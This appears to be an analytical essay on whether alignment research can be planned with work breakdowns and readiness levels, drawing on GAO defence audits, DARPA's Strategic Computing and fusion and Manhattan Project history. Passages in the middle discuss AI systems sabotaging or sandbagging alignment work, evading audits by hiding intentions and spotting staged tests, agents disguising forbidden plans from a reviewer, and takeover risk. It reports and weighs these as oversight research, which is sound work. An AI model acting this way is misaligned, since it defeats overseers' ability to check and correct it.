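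Planners also need somebody to choose which projects to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could do this for AI safety. Experienced researchers compared pairs of research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. *TASTE* kept the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, and estimated that another experienced researcher would agree with their choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

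With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and no web searches. More effort might improve both scores. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would succeed.

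*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers in the same fields later published. The models usually found the right topics and general methods, but rarely the concrete approaches that people pursued. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A busy reviewer may therefore miss a weak idea in a well-written proposal.

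### What becomes scarce

Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. In a WBS, each benchmark would then be the acceptance test for a work package. The search is already cheap. At their figure of about $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the computing time for training. They paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

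In the earlier three-task example, C takes four months and has to wait five months for B. Suppose B is stating a problem and building a trustworthy test for it, and C is searching for a solution. If agents cut C from four months to two days, the project still takes just over five months. Adding more agents to C could then save at most two days, so a manager would do better to put people on B.

Mathematics is an easier case because B is often done already. Mathematicians have stated many open problems exactly, and Bowkis and colleagues count proving a result among the tasks where experts reliably agree on what is correct. Computers can also check proofs written in a formal language. If an AI system attempted 1,000 such problems and solved 100, a proof checker could pick out the correct proofs.

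Reviewers of alignment proposals would have a harder job than mathematicians. Suppose agents wrote 1,000 proposals, 10 percent of them good, and reviewers sorted good from bad correctly 77 percent of the time, the same rate as the humans in TASTE. The reviewers would accept 77 good proposals and 207 bad ones, so only 27 percent of the accepted proposals would be good. Mathematicians would avoid these false positives, though they would still have to decide which theorems were worth proving.

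Wen and colleagues question whether AI researchers need good taste, since agents could try many directions and keep whichever scores best. This works for problems that have a score, but Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. They propose automating some of that work too, for instance by training a model on the failures of earlier generations to predict those of the next. If such predictions proved accurate, AI systems could help write the WBS as well as carry it out, though Soares would expect the predictions to miss the failures that matter most.

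### Errors that nobody notices

Leike's proposal in *A minimal viable product for alignment* depends on people recognising good alignment research when an AI system produces it. Readers argued about whether people could do this. One objected that a system trained to write proposals that reviewers like will also learn to write proposals that fool them. This reader argued that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page documents that look good to a reviewer will be good, so a search for documents that look good will mostly find bad ones.

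Another reader answered that this argument would apply to human researchers too, and that people find good work in mathematics and physics far easier to recognise than to produce. The objector replied that those fields have precise concepts, which alignment lacks, and that human researchers can inspect their own reasoning as well as the finished proposal. Leike doubted that unaided reviewers could reject every bad proposal, but he was optimistic that people with AI assistants would be better at judging proposals than at writing them.

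Bowkis and colleagues give a fuller version of the worry, and it applies even if the AI researchers are doing their best. Many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is unreliable. A researcher may have to decide, for example, how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

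Errors can also arise when people combine individually sound results. Suppose ten papers each support the safety of a new model, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, that chance rises to at least one in ten. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce papers faster than anyone can trace which assumptions the papers share.

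In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a medium called the ether before they gave up the idea. But Bowkis and colleagues fear that developers would discover a mistaken safety assessment only after releasing a dangerous system.

Carlsmith proposes using the research that people can check to improve how they check the rest. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialities would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help, using debate or another oversight method. Success would be some evidence that the method lets people judge work beyond their expertise. Developers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

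Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, so the two sides mostly disagree about how much to expect from them. They think existing oversight methods cannot combine pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions, which a safety assessment requires. Omissions are also a problem, because a person can check whether an idea the assistant identifies as missing matters, but has nothing to check when the assistant reports that nothing is missing.

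### Deliberate sabotage

An AI system with goals of its own might do alignment research badly on purpose, or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks that people would then need much stricter checks, because the system would be choosing errors to escape them. He has three replies:

- The first systems able to do this research may have no such goals, especially if they arrive soon and resemble current models.
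- If they do have them, developers may be able to detect the problem and train it away.
- If that fails too, developers might still get useful work out of an untrustworthy system by accepting only results they can check thoroughly.

Carlsmith calls the last option scary and would use it only temporarily. It would also work much better for experiments than for conceptual research, so a developer who depended on it would again need well-specified problems.

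In the bumpers proposal, Anthropic replies that a system of roughly human ability would struggle to evade every audit at once. It would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal activity, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from many staged ones. Anthropic wants researchers to test this by building deliberately misaligned models and trying to get them past the audits. Any model that got through would reveal a weakness, but if none did, that would be only indirect evidence of safety, because researchers can try only a few of the possible kinds of misalignment.

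Chen and colleagues checked their own study for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. These figures are reassuring about agents that were not trying hard to hide, but less informative about a determined saboteur. They also exclude any cheating that the monitor missed.

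### Too little time

Research that makes AI more capable often comes with a ready-made score, so AI systems may speed it up before they can do much for alignment. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training. A failure that appears only after an agent has worked for several days would take far longer to study, and Chen and colleagues expect this to slow progress on alignment.

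Carlsmith accepts that time could run out even after someone builds an alignment MVP. He answers that companies and governments will also have to slow the development of more capable systems, and that the alternatives, such as counting on the problem to be easy, are no more comforting. Anthropic similarly says that its plan may require competitors and regulators to allow developers as long as they need. One researcher who had presented a similar plan in a talk put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent if companies built transformative AI within ten years and followed the plan. The researcher later regretted sounding relaxed about such a large risk.

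Even people who like Leike's idea see reasons to start some of the research now. One of them replied that alignment might contain long chains of work in which each result depends on the one before. Thousands of AI researchers could run thousands of experiments at once, but they could not shorten such a chain much. To give them a head start, people would have to identify the results that later research will need and start on those first. That requires at least a rough dependency graph extending beyond the next step.

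## What readiness levels did for NASA and the Department of Defense

NASA invented readiness levels, but most of the evidence about their results comes from the Department of Defense. The department often commits to a weapon before all its technologies work, and GAO has repeatedly compared such programmes with ones that began with proven technology.

### What happened to programmes that started early

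GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) examined 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programmes and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. Auditors asked the managers of each technology which readiness level it had reached when it was added to the product, and the answers ranged from 2 to 9. GAO had cost and schedule results for four products, and the two with the more mature technologies did much better.

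| Product | TRL of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 for the infrared sensor, helmet display and avionics; 5 for the engine and rotor | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant antiarmor submunition | 2 for the acoustic sensor; 3 for four others | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 for the solar cells | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 for the adaptive cruise control and voice controls | None | None |

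The submunition was a small guided weapon meant to find tanks by their sound. When the Army launched the programme, the acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies, and the Army did not build a prototype for more than six years. The programme manager could not fall back on an older technology because the Army had none that could do the job.

These cases can't show how much maturity matters in general. The managers rated their own technologies after seeing at least some of the results. GAO chose the companies because they were good at developing advanced products quickly, and it chose a mix of weapon programmes with and without problems. It also warns that changes to the Comanche's scope and funding contributed to the overrun.

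GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) provides a larger comparison, covering 62 weapon programmes. In programmes where every critical technology had reached TRL 7 by the start of development, development costs grew by an average of 2.6 percent and the schedule slipped by less than a month. In the other programmes, development costs grew by 32.3 percent and the average delay was more than 20 months. The cost per finished unit rose by less than 1 percent in the first group and by 30 percent in the second.

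The programmes that met the department's standard, TRL 6, averaged 8.4 percent growth in development costs. About half of them had also reached TRL 7. If the 8.4 percent is a simple average, the programmes that had reached only TRL 6 averaged about 14 percent.

Only 16 percent of the programmes, or about 10 of the 62, counted as mature, though. GAO's main table of cost growth covers 27 programmes, and if the comparison uses the same 27, the mature group may have had only about four. A year earlier, GAO had reviewed 52 programmes and found a similar difference, with cost growth of 4.8 percent for mature technologies and 34.9 percent for immature ones. But GAO repeats its review every year, so the two sets probably overlap heavily. GAO (2008) reviewed 72 programmes and found none that had met its standards for technology, design and production at the right times, which means that few programmes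 had followed GAO's advice fully enough to test it.

The Army's Future Combat Systems was one of the largest programmes to start with immature technology. It was meant to combine 14 weapon systems with an information network. By 2007, its estimated cost had risen from $85.5 billion to $131.7 billion. In March 2008, GAO reported that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature, though some of the 42 may have met the Department of Defense's lower standard. By then the Army had spent $12 billion over five years and was halfway through its development schedule and budget. The programme also relied on new communications systems from other programmes, which had their own cost and schedule problems. It ended in 2011, which GAO attributes to the technical problems, the Army's acquisition strategy, the cost and insufficient oversight.

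An academic study of overruns in 37 weapon systems, *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015), only partly supports GAO's figures. It found that guidance on technology maturity made a difference to schedules but not to costs, while guidance on design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, made a difference to both. Olechowski and colleagues cite this study in favour of readiness levels but mention only the effect on schedules. The evidence that mature technology prevents delays is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saves money.

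### Whether waiting caused the better results

Programmes that start with mature technology may overrun less because waiting helped them, or because they had chosen easier technology.

GAO thinks it helps to finish a technology before product development begins. While the technology is in the laboratory, a small team can fail a test, learn from it and try again. Once product development is under way, the same failure also delays a large engineering force. Industry experts told GAO that solving a problem before product development can save ten times as much as solving it afterwards. But managers are under pressure to move ahead with unfinished technology. A defence manager who asked for another year to finish a technology could lose the funding for the programme's next phase.

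However, easy technologies usually mature sooner than hard ones, and a product made from easy technologies should overrun less whether or not anyone checks their readiness. Ford wanted drivers to control the windows and radio by voice, while the Army wanted an infrared system far better than anything on its existing helicopters. We would expect the Army's project to have more trouble even if both had started at the same TRL.

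Part of the difference also depends on when people start counting. Ford worked on its voice controls for more than ten years before putting them in a car, and none of that time counted as a delay, because the car's schedule had not begun. Suppose engineers expect a new sensor to take four years but it takes six, and the aircraft around it takes another five. A programme that includes the sensor's development is scheduled for nine years and takes 11, so it finishes two years late. A programme that starts once the sensor is ready is scheduled for five years and finishes on time. Users get the aircraft 11 years after work on the sensor begins either way, but the second programme meets its schedule and does not pay an aircraft team to wait for the sensor.

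In GAO's Comanche case, the engine and rotor started at TRL 5 and caused fewer problems than the infrared sensor and avionics, which started at TRL 3. All four had the same programme management and budget changes, so these can't explain the difference. The engine and rotor may still have been easier to develop.

The Marine Corps' amphibious assault vehicle is better evidence for waiting, because its technology was hard to develop. The Marines wanted a vehicle that could cross open water at 20 to 25 knots, which required a compact engine of 2,700 horsepower. The Office of Naval Research judged that the engine was not ready, and officials postponed the programme from 1991 to 1995 while engineers worked on the engine. By 1999 a prototype had met the targets for power, size and weight, and the programme was within 15 percent of its cost and schedule estimates.

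By 2007, when the vehicle was called the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, its unit cost had risen by about a third and tests had exposed reliability failures. GAO noted that this happened even though the programme had achieved mature technology and a stable design. Waiting had apparently solved the engine problem, but a vehicle can fail for many other reasons.

Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues call for studies that consider technology maturity, design maturity, planned duration and complexity together. Such a study might show how much of the difference remains between equally ambitious programmes.

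A manager can use the correlation to forecast delays without knowing its cause. Immature technology is a good reason to expect delay, and GAO suggests that if the department will not wait, it should at least raise its cost estimates. The cause matters more to someone deciding whether to postpone a project. If projects overrun because their technologies are hard to develop, postponing helps only if people use the time to solve the technical problems.

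### Why holding an assessment is not enough

A programme can score poorly on a readiness assessment and still go ahead. In *A framework for evaluating technology readiness, system quality, and program performance*, Azizian, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2011) examined whether defence programmes that used formal readiness assessments had better results. Olechowski and colleagues report that Azizian's team found no significant correlation between the assessments and either system quality or programme performance. In the thesis version, performance covers cost, schedule, customer satisfaction and productivity.

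This result is compatible with GAO's. GAO compared programmes by how mature their technologies were, whereas Azizian and colleagues looked at whether anyone had formally assessed that maturity. An assessment can improve the outcome only if managers act on a low score. The lack of a significant correlation also doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

GAO has become more careful about what it claims an assessment can do. In 1999 it wrote that readiness levels could predict the likely consequences of putting an immature technology into a product. In its 2020 guide, it wrote that an assessment does not measure a project's risk or its ability to meet its cost, schedule and performance goals. An assessment can identify particular gaps, such as missing test data, which other specialists can use to estimate the risk. Both positions are reasonable, because a score may predict the average result for many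 programmes and still be a poor guide to any one of them.

### What users find difficult

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google, and grouped their difficulties with readiness levels into 15 challenges. Seven concern complex systems, and include the lack of guidance on whether separately rated parts will work together. Anyone rating research would probably worry more about the subjectivity of the scores, the imprecision of the scale, waivers, and the effort and confidence needed to reach the next level.

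Scores are subjective partly because the people who know a technology best often want it to succeed. Someone at John Deere said that "the person who favors the technology will interpret the TRL higher" than everyone else does. GAO warns that contractors may be too optimistic before they have won a contract. Outside reviewers help, but in a field as small as alignment, many of the qualified reviewers will have worked on the method or a competing one.

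The scale is imprecise because words such as "demonstration" and "validation" can refer to different tests. At Bombardier, one reviewer might ask for a physical test when another would accept a simulation. The definitions also don't explain how to score a technology that passes some tests and fails others, such as an interpretability tool that finds one kind of hidden goal but misses another. A manager at John Deere thought the criteria should be specific to the type of product. Alignment researchers might similarly need separate criteria for each kind of failure they want a method to catch.

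More testing can lower a readiness score. An environmental satellite programme run by the Departments of Defense and Commerce began with only one of its 14 critical technologies mature. The contractor's later tests showed that one technology was less mature than people had thought.

A waiver lets a project pass a gate with a technology below the required level. At BP, 15people must sign it, including engineers, independent verifiers and vice-presidents. In the Department of Defense, the official responsible for the gate decides whether to grant one after considering the project manager's plan for reducing the risk. Olechowski and colleagues found no formal waiver procedure at the other organisations, although projects often reach a gate with a technology that is not ready.

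In *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016), 113 people ranked the 15 challenges by choosing the most and least critical in each of 15 sets of five. Each challenge appeared five times, so a person could give it a score from −5 to 5. The difficulty of integrating components had the highest average score, 1.83, and the next three challenges also concerned whole systems. Confidence and imprecision both averaged 0.35, effort 0.26, subjectivity 0.15 and waivers −0.81. Tomaschek and colleagues warn against ranking the challenges in the middle, because their scores are close and people disagreed widely.

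The choice of respondents may have affected the order. Most came through a society for systems engineers, who could be expected to care about system problems, and most worked in aerospace or defence. People who manage early research might rank effort and confidence higher. The researchers later combined the interviews and a survey in *Technology readiness levels: Shortcomings and improvement opportunities* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020). They again found that users considered the system problems most critical, even though other researchers had already proposed ways to deal with them.

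### How hard the next level will be

A TRL records what people have already demonstrated, so two technologies at the same level can have very different prospects. BP had new valves for a blowout preventer, the equipment that seals an oil well in an emergency. They were at TRL 3 because nobody had tested them under the sea. An engineering manager said BP could get them to TRL 5 quickly and easily by putting them in a pressure chamber. The Comanche's infrared sensor also started at TRL 3, but about ten years later it had not passed TRL 5.

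BP's engineers knew which test the valves needed and expected them to pass, while the Comanche's engineers still had to make their technology work. Both technologies scored 3, so a manager who saw only the scores could not tell these situations apart.

Mankins, who wrote NASA's nine-level definitions, proposed a second scale to record the difference. The research and development degree of difficulty (R&D³) rates how hard it will be to move a technology from its present TRL to the one the project needs. Scores run from 1, the easiest, to 5, which Mankins reserved for cases that require a fundamental breakthrough. The valves might have scored 1, while the infrared sensor would have scored much higher.

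Advancement Degree of Difficulty, the other measure that GAO describes, requires more detail. Assessors answer questions about design, manufacturing, software, testing and operations. They use the answers to work out what the team still has to do, how much it will cost, how long it will take and how likely the team is to fail.

Olechowski and colleagues report that neither measure is popular in industry. NASA told them that it had no standard way to estimate the effort needed to reach the next level. The best confidence measure they found was at Alstom, whose innovation team plots each technology's chance of success against its expected commercial value. Elsewhere, people generally relied on instinct.

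Instinct is more reliable when people have done something similar before. Engineers have pressure-tested many valves, so they can make a good guess about the next one. Debate, which the illustrative ratings above placed at TRL 3, has no such history, because nobody has taken an oversight method from a laboratory demonstration to dependable use on work that people cannot check. A difficulty score for debate would therefore mostly be a forecast by experts who disagree.

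The score would still be worth recording. Suppose two alignment methods are both at TRL 3. One needs six months of testing and has a 90 percent chance of reaching TRL 4. The other needs a new theoretical idea, and experts put its chance of reaching that level within two years between 5 and 50 percent. A funder might reasonably support both, but a company should schedule only the first.

### Choices for a technology that falls short

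When a technology falls below the gate, GAO says a programme can wait, substitute another technology or lower the requirement. The Navy did the last two when it designed the Virginia-class submarine. It wanted a new rubber-based system for launching torpedoes, but the material failed an endurance test. The Navy used the launcher from an older submarine instead and accepted small increases in weight and cost. Engineers kept working on the new system, which the Navy planned to install from the fourth submarine onwards.

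The Comanche's manager asked for a similar compromise. The officials who set the helicopter's requirements refused, and they also rejected a more mature infrared sensor because it was heavier. The manager then had to develop the new sensor within the programme, where any delay to it could delay the helicopter.

An AI company could keep a model out of a particular use until the safety method for that use had passed its tests, but competition makes this difficult. Even in consumer electronics, where much less is at stake, Olechowski and colleagues found that companies often launch a new version within 12 months, although new technologies can take two or three years. Companies that waited successfully also paid people to keep developing the technology in the meantime. In 1999, GAO found that 79 percent of the Department of Defense's research and development money went to specific weapons, so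 immature technologies often had to join a weapon programme to get funding. An alignment team would have a similar problem if its budget depended on the next model release.

Substitution requires a mature alternative. If an automated monitor is not ready, a company can have people review a model's work, provided they can understand it and have enough time. If people cannot check the work, the company has no mature method to substitute and is in much the same position as the submunition's manager.

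That makes lowering the requirement the most practical choice for many AI developers. A company would ask the model to do less, but would have to keep its safety standard the same. For instance, it could let an agent run experiments whose results people can verify, but not let it assess the safety of the next model. The company would lose some of the agent's benefit, as the Navy did with its launcher when it accepted a heavier one. That loss would be harder to accept if the company had built the agent mainly to do research that people cannot check.

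## What happened when unsettled science was run as a project

The weapon programmes GAO studied mostly depended on engineers getting a known kind of device to work. Other government programmes have set deadlines for scientific discoveries. The one closest to alignment research is Strategic Computing, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 1983 to 1993 to try to create machine intelligence.

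### Strategic Computing

DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme. It commissioned a history of the programme but stopped funding the history before it was finished. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) draws on interviews and on documents that former staff had kept in their attics and garages.

The plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), arranged the work as a pyramid. Shared facilities, such as computer networks and a chip-making service, formed the base. Microchips came next, then new kinds of computer, then four AI abilities: vision, speech recognition, understanding English, and expert systems, which apply an expert's rules to a narrow problem. Three military applications were near the top: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots, and a planning system for naval commanders.

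The plan also included timelines up to 1993, with linked targets for each layer. It included the caveat that this was "not a closed 'PERT' system chart" and left room for new opportunities.

The timelines were a compromise. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to fund computing research and see what it made possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications and dates to show Congress. The argument for dates, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*, is that a sponsor needs milestones to tell whether an investment is on course. Kahn asked researchers across the country what their fields could achieve in five or ten years, and supplied the dates on condition that the plan named no author.

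An earlier draft had admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". The self-driving vehicle needed several. To cross open country at up to 60 km/h, it would need a vision system running at 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. Computers of the time ran at 30 to 40 million, so the plan relied on at least a 250-fold improvement. Researchers also had to discover how a computer could recognise what was in an image, a problem that faster hardware alone would not solve.

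| Part of the programme | Early goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker | Achieved |
| Understanding English | Answer naval officers' questions in ordinary English | Better than the planned milestones |
| Expert systems | A general-purpose system running 30,000 rules | Success only with systems custom-built for one task |
| Vision | Reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993 | Not achieved |
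| Self-driving vehicle | 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | A top speed of 20 km/h on a road in 1987; cancellation in 1988 |
| Pilot's assistant | Help with navigation, tactics and monitoring the aircraft | Some useful components, then cancellation |
| Naval planning | Assess forces and suggest plans | Two working expert systems |

The vehicle's contractor, Martin Marietta, started work in August 1984, but most of the vision researchers who were meant to supply the vehicle's software did not have contracts until 1985 or 1986. Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications, had asked vision researchers for a reasonable schedule. He thought the one they proposed was too cautious and made it about 20 percent more demanding, then accepted a compromise when they objected.

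DARPA then added an extra demonstration for May 1985, in which the vehicle covered about a kilometre of road in just under 18 minutes. Following a road was much harder than anyone had expected. Shadows, low sun and dirt on the tarmac caused the vehicle to make errors. One road-following program worked only on flat ground, and its replacement handled hills but not curves.

Because another demonstration was always a few months away, the engineers chose safe, off-the-shelf methods and had little time to try the researchers' new ones. Roland and Shiman call this the "tyranny of the demonstration". In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 km/h on the road, 4 km/h faster than required. A review panel visited the next day, and one of its members, the vision researcher Takeo Kanade, complained that the work was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle the following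 April, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase. The vehicle had kept passing its tests, so a manager who looked only at the milestones would have thought the research was going well.

Carnegie Mellon University had meanwhile built a cheaper vehicle for testing risky methods at very low speed, free from Martin Marietta's schedule. Its researchers carried on after the cancellation, and a later version that used neural networks reached 62 miles per hour on the highway. Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so a work breakdown structure for machine intelligence based on the 1983 plan would have left out the branch that turned out to be most important.

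Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "failed for want of connection", because its parts never came together as one system. They also describe budget cuts, frequent staff changes and at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Gwern suggests in *ARPA and SCI* that many of the goals were premature.

The results for the four AI abilities support Gwern's explanation. All four had the same agency, the same budget crisis and much the same planning, yet only two succeeded. Vision and expert systems, which had looked the most promising at the start, fell short. Speech recognition succeeded, although DARPA had withdrawn its support in 1976 because progress seemed too slow. The experts' forecasts were therefore a poor guide to which discoveries were close.

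One DARPA manager, Stephen Squires, used a method closer to readiness levels. He gave new ideas small budgets and increased the budgets as projects demonstrated more ability, so he could reward progress without predicting when it would come. Teams changed one component of a system at a time to see what difference it made. Roland and Shiman consider this method arguably the most successful of the management schemes. It helped bring massively parallel computers, which divide a job among many processors, into practical use, although they remained difficult to program.

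### The National Cancer Program

In December 1970 a panel advising the US Senate had similarly claimed that cancer research was ready for a large programme. As Rettig (1977) recounts in *Cancer Crusade*, the panel accepted that scientists did not fully understand cancer. But it said the past decade's advances had opened up much more promising areas of research, and that the country needed a national programme to exploit them. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act a year later, despite opposition from the National Institutes of Health and most biomedical scientists.

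The National Cancer Institute had a flow-chart method for planning research, called the convergence technique, in which successive steps led towards a medical goal. The Institute of Medicine committee that reviewed the national plan objected that the plan gave the impression that nearly all the important ideas were already in hand.

That resembles the argument that alignment research has not yet found its first paradigm, but the cancer programme is weak evidence for either side. Cancer is still the second leading cause of death in the United States, as it was in 1971, but many treatments have improved. The programme's goal, "the conquest of cancer", was too vague for anyone to tell whether the programme had missed it. The plan may also have had limited influence. The National Academies' *Guiding Cancer Control* (2019) describes American efforts against cancer, from biology to hospice care,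 as hundreds of largely independent activities with no overarching strategy, despite occasional national plans.

### The National Ignition Campaign

Fusion researchers set themselves a much clearer target, ignition, which means that fusion releases more energy than the lasers used to start it deliver. The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams to compress a fuel pellet until its atoms fuse. A congressional report reproduced by the American Institute of Physics dates the goal to the early 1990s and the plan for the ignition campaign to the mid-2000s. Construction of the $3.5 billion facility ended in 2009. According to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012), the campaign formally began in October 2010 and had to achieve ignition by 30 September 2012.

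Doubts grew as the deadline approached. Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* (2011) reported that Steve Koonin, the Department of Energy's undersecretary for science, had warned that success by then was not certain. In May 2012, about 120 scientists met to work out what they did not understand (Quintenz, 2012). For the Department of Energy's *Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012), officials asked each outside reviewer to estimate the probability of ignition by the end of that year. The review concluded that the campaign would almost certainly miss the milestone.

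Nuclear News (2013) reported that the facility had achieved about one-tenth of the conditions for ignition, and that experts saw too many uncertainties to predict whether the approach would ever work.

The schedule had depended on computer simulations of inertial confinement fusion (ICF). In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition*, an official named Deeney said the schedule was "predicated on the ICF codes being a good guide". The simulations did not match the real implosions. *NIF quest hobbled from the start* (2016), an opinion piece in Physics Today, fairly blamed an "absurdly ambitious deadline", but a planner who trusted the simulations could have thought the deadline reasonable. An alignment plan could fail in the same way if it relied on experiments with small models to predict how long it would take to make a method work on large ones.

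The National Nuclear Security Administration, which funds the facility, then changed its goal. AIP reported in 2016 that officials were asking whether, not when, the facility could reach ignition in its current configuration. They gave themselves several years to find out and, if it couldn't, to explain why. A manager can reasonably set a date for that kind of goal, because a team can promise to report whether an approach looks feasible without promising that it is.

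The facility achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, ten years after the deadline, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. At the end of 2012, officials had said that they were "much, much closer" to the goal (quoted in Moses 2012). They may have been right, but nobody could tell from that judgement or the one-tenth figure that the rest would take a decade.

### The Manhattan Project and Polaris

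Supporters of large planned programmes often point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Polaris, the US Navy's first submarine-launched nuclear missile. Both succeeded, but probably not because managers planned every step.

Project managers now usually define the mission and the system at the start, then carry out the work in phases. In *Lost Roots*, Lenfle and Loch contrast this approach with the famous projects that the profession claims as its origins. Those projects began with goals beyond what was then possible. *Lost Roots* attributes their success to trial and error and to parallel trials, from which managers chose the best.

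The Manhattan Project pursued two plutonium and three uranium routes to the material for a bomb, according to Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020). In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that their first design for a plutonium bomb would not work, because plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons. They reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a design that a small group had already been studying, and tested it successfully in July 1945. Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011) uses the project as a case of managers facing problems they could not have listed in advance. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, understood that this required flexibility, according to *Has Megaproject management lost its way* (2017).

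Parallel work saves time but costs more. Suppose three methods each take two years to test and each has an independent 50 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent, whether a team tests them together or one after another. Testing them together takes two years and requires three trials. A team that tests them in turn and stops at the first success runs 1.75 trials on average, but it may need six years.

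Parallel efforts help less when they rely on the same assumption. DARPA also tried parallel work when it paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop general-purpose expert systems, and neither succeeded. Jack Schwartz, who later ran DARPA's computing office, had argued that existing expert systems worked through clever programming for particular problems, and that researchers had found no general principles behind them. If he was right, both companies were relying on the same false assumption, and a third contractor would probably not have helped.

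The Manhattan Project also began after its central discovery. Nuclear fission had been discovered in 1938, so the project's scientists had a physical process to exploit and knew what a successful bomb would do. Alignment researchers could copy the parallel trials, but for some parts of the problem they do not yet have a comparable discovery to work from.

Polaris is famous among planners for producing PERT, a method of scheduling dependent tasks with network charts. *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation* (Chao, 2026) gives the conventional account, in which the Navy faced immature technologies and intense time pressure, and PERT sped up the work. But Harvey Sapolsky, in his 1972 history of the programme, found that PERT had little effect on how engineers worked, and that its main value was to convince outsiders that the Navy's managers were in control, which discouraged interference.

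Roland and Shiman write that Strategic Computing, like the Polaris and Atlas missile programmes, had an elaborate plan that helped to sell the programme but had little to do with daily operations. Such a plan can still be useful if it protects researchers' funding. But if Polaris's plan had little to do with its daily operations, its success is poor evidence that a dependency graph helps people make discoveries.

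Lenfle and Loch think the profession forgot its origins during the 1960s, when the Department of Defense under Robert McNamara moved towards tighter control. They write that project management was left with "moderately novel projects with a clear mission". That description would cover building a secure datacentre for testing AI agents, but not working out how to supervise systems more capable than people.

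### Readiness scales made for science

It may be possible to rate how well scientists understand something even when nobody can schedule a discovery. The European Space Agency (ESA) does this for satellites that observe the Earth. Its *Science Readiness Levels SRL Handbook* (2020) defines each level, lists the questions assessors must address and gives guidance on the evidence required. ESA modelled it on its handbook for technology readiness levels, and has since replaced it with the *Scientific Readiness Levels Handbook* (2024). The ratings help ESA choose mission concepts, decide which to carry out and plan preparatory studies.

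A separate score for science is useful because an instrument can work before scientists know how to interpret its readings. A radar might be ready to fly, for example, while researchers still disagree about how to calculate a forest's mass from its signal. Similarly, an interpretability tool may run reliably on a large model while researchers disagree about what the patterns it finds mean, and a single TRL could hide that disagreement. But ESA's scale starts with an idea of what a mission should observe, so it would suit a well-stated subproblem better than the search for subproblems that no one has identified yet.

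Behavioural scientists proposed their own scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, one group published suggestions for how their field could help governments. IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues, in *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy*, urged extreme care in applying the field's findings and proposed evidence readiness levels modelled on NASA's nine levels. The University of Oxford's *NASA-style caution needed before allowing research to influence policy* said the levels would ensure that researchers had tested new ideas adequately before governments adopted them.

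In a reply titled *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19*, the head of a team that does behavioural science for governments called the proposal "undermining and unhelpful", because policymakers could use it as a reason to ignore the field. *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets* was more welcoming and agreed that the field often fails to reach level 1. But it argued that scientists cannot stay silent until they are certain, since conspiracy theories may fill the gap.

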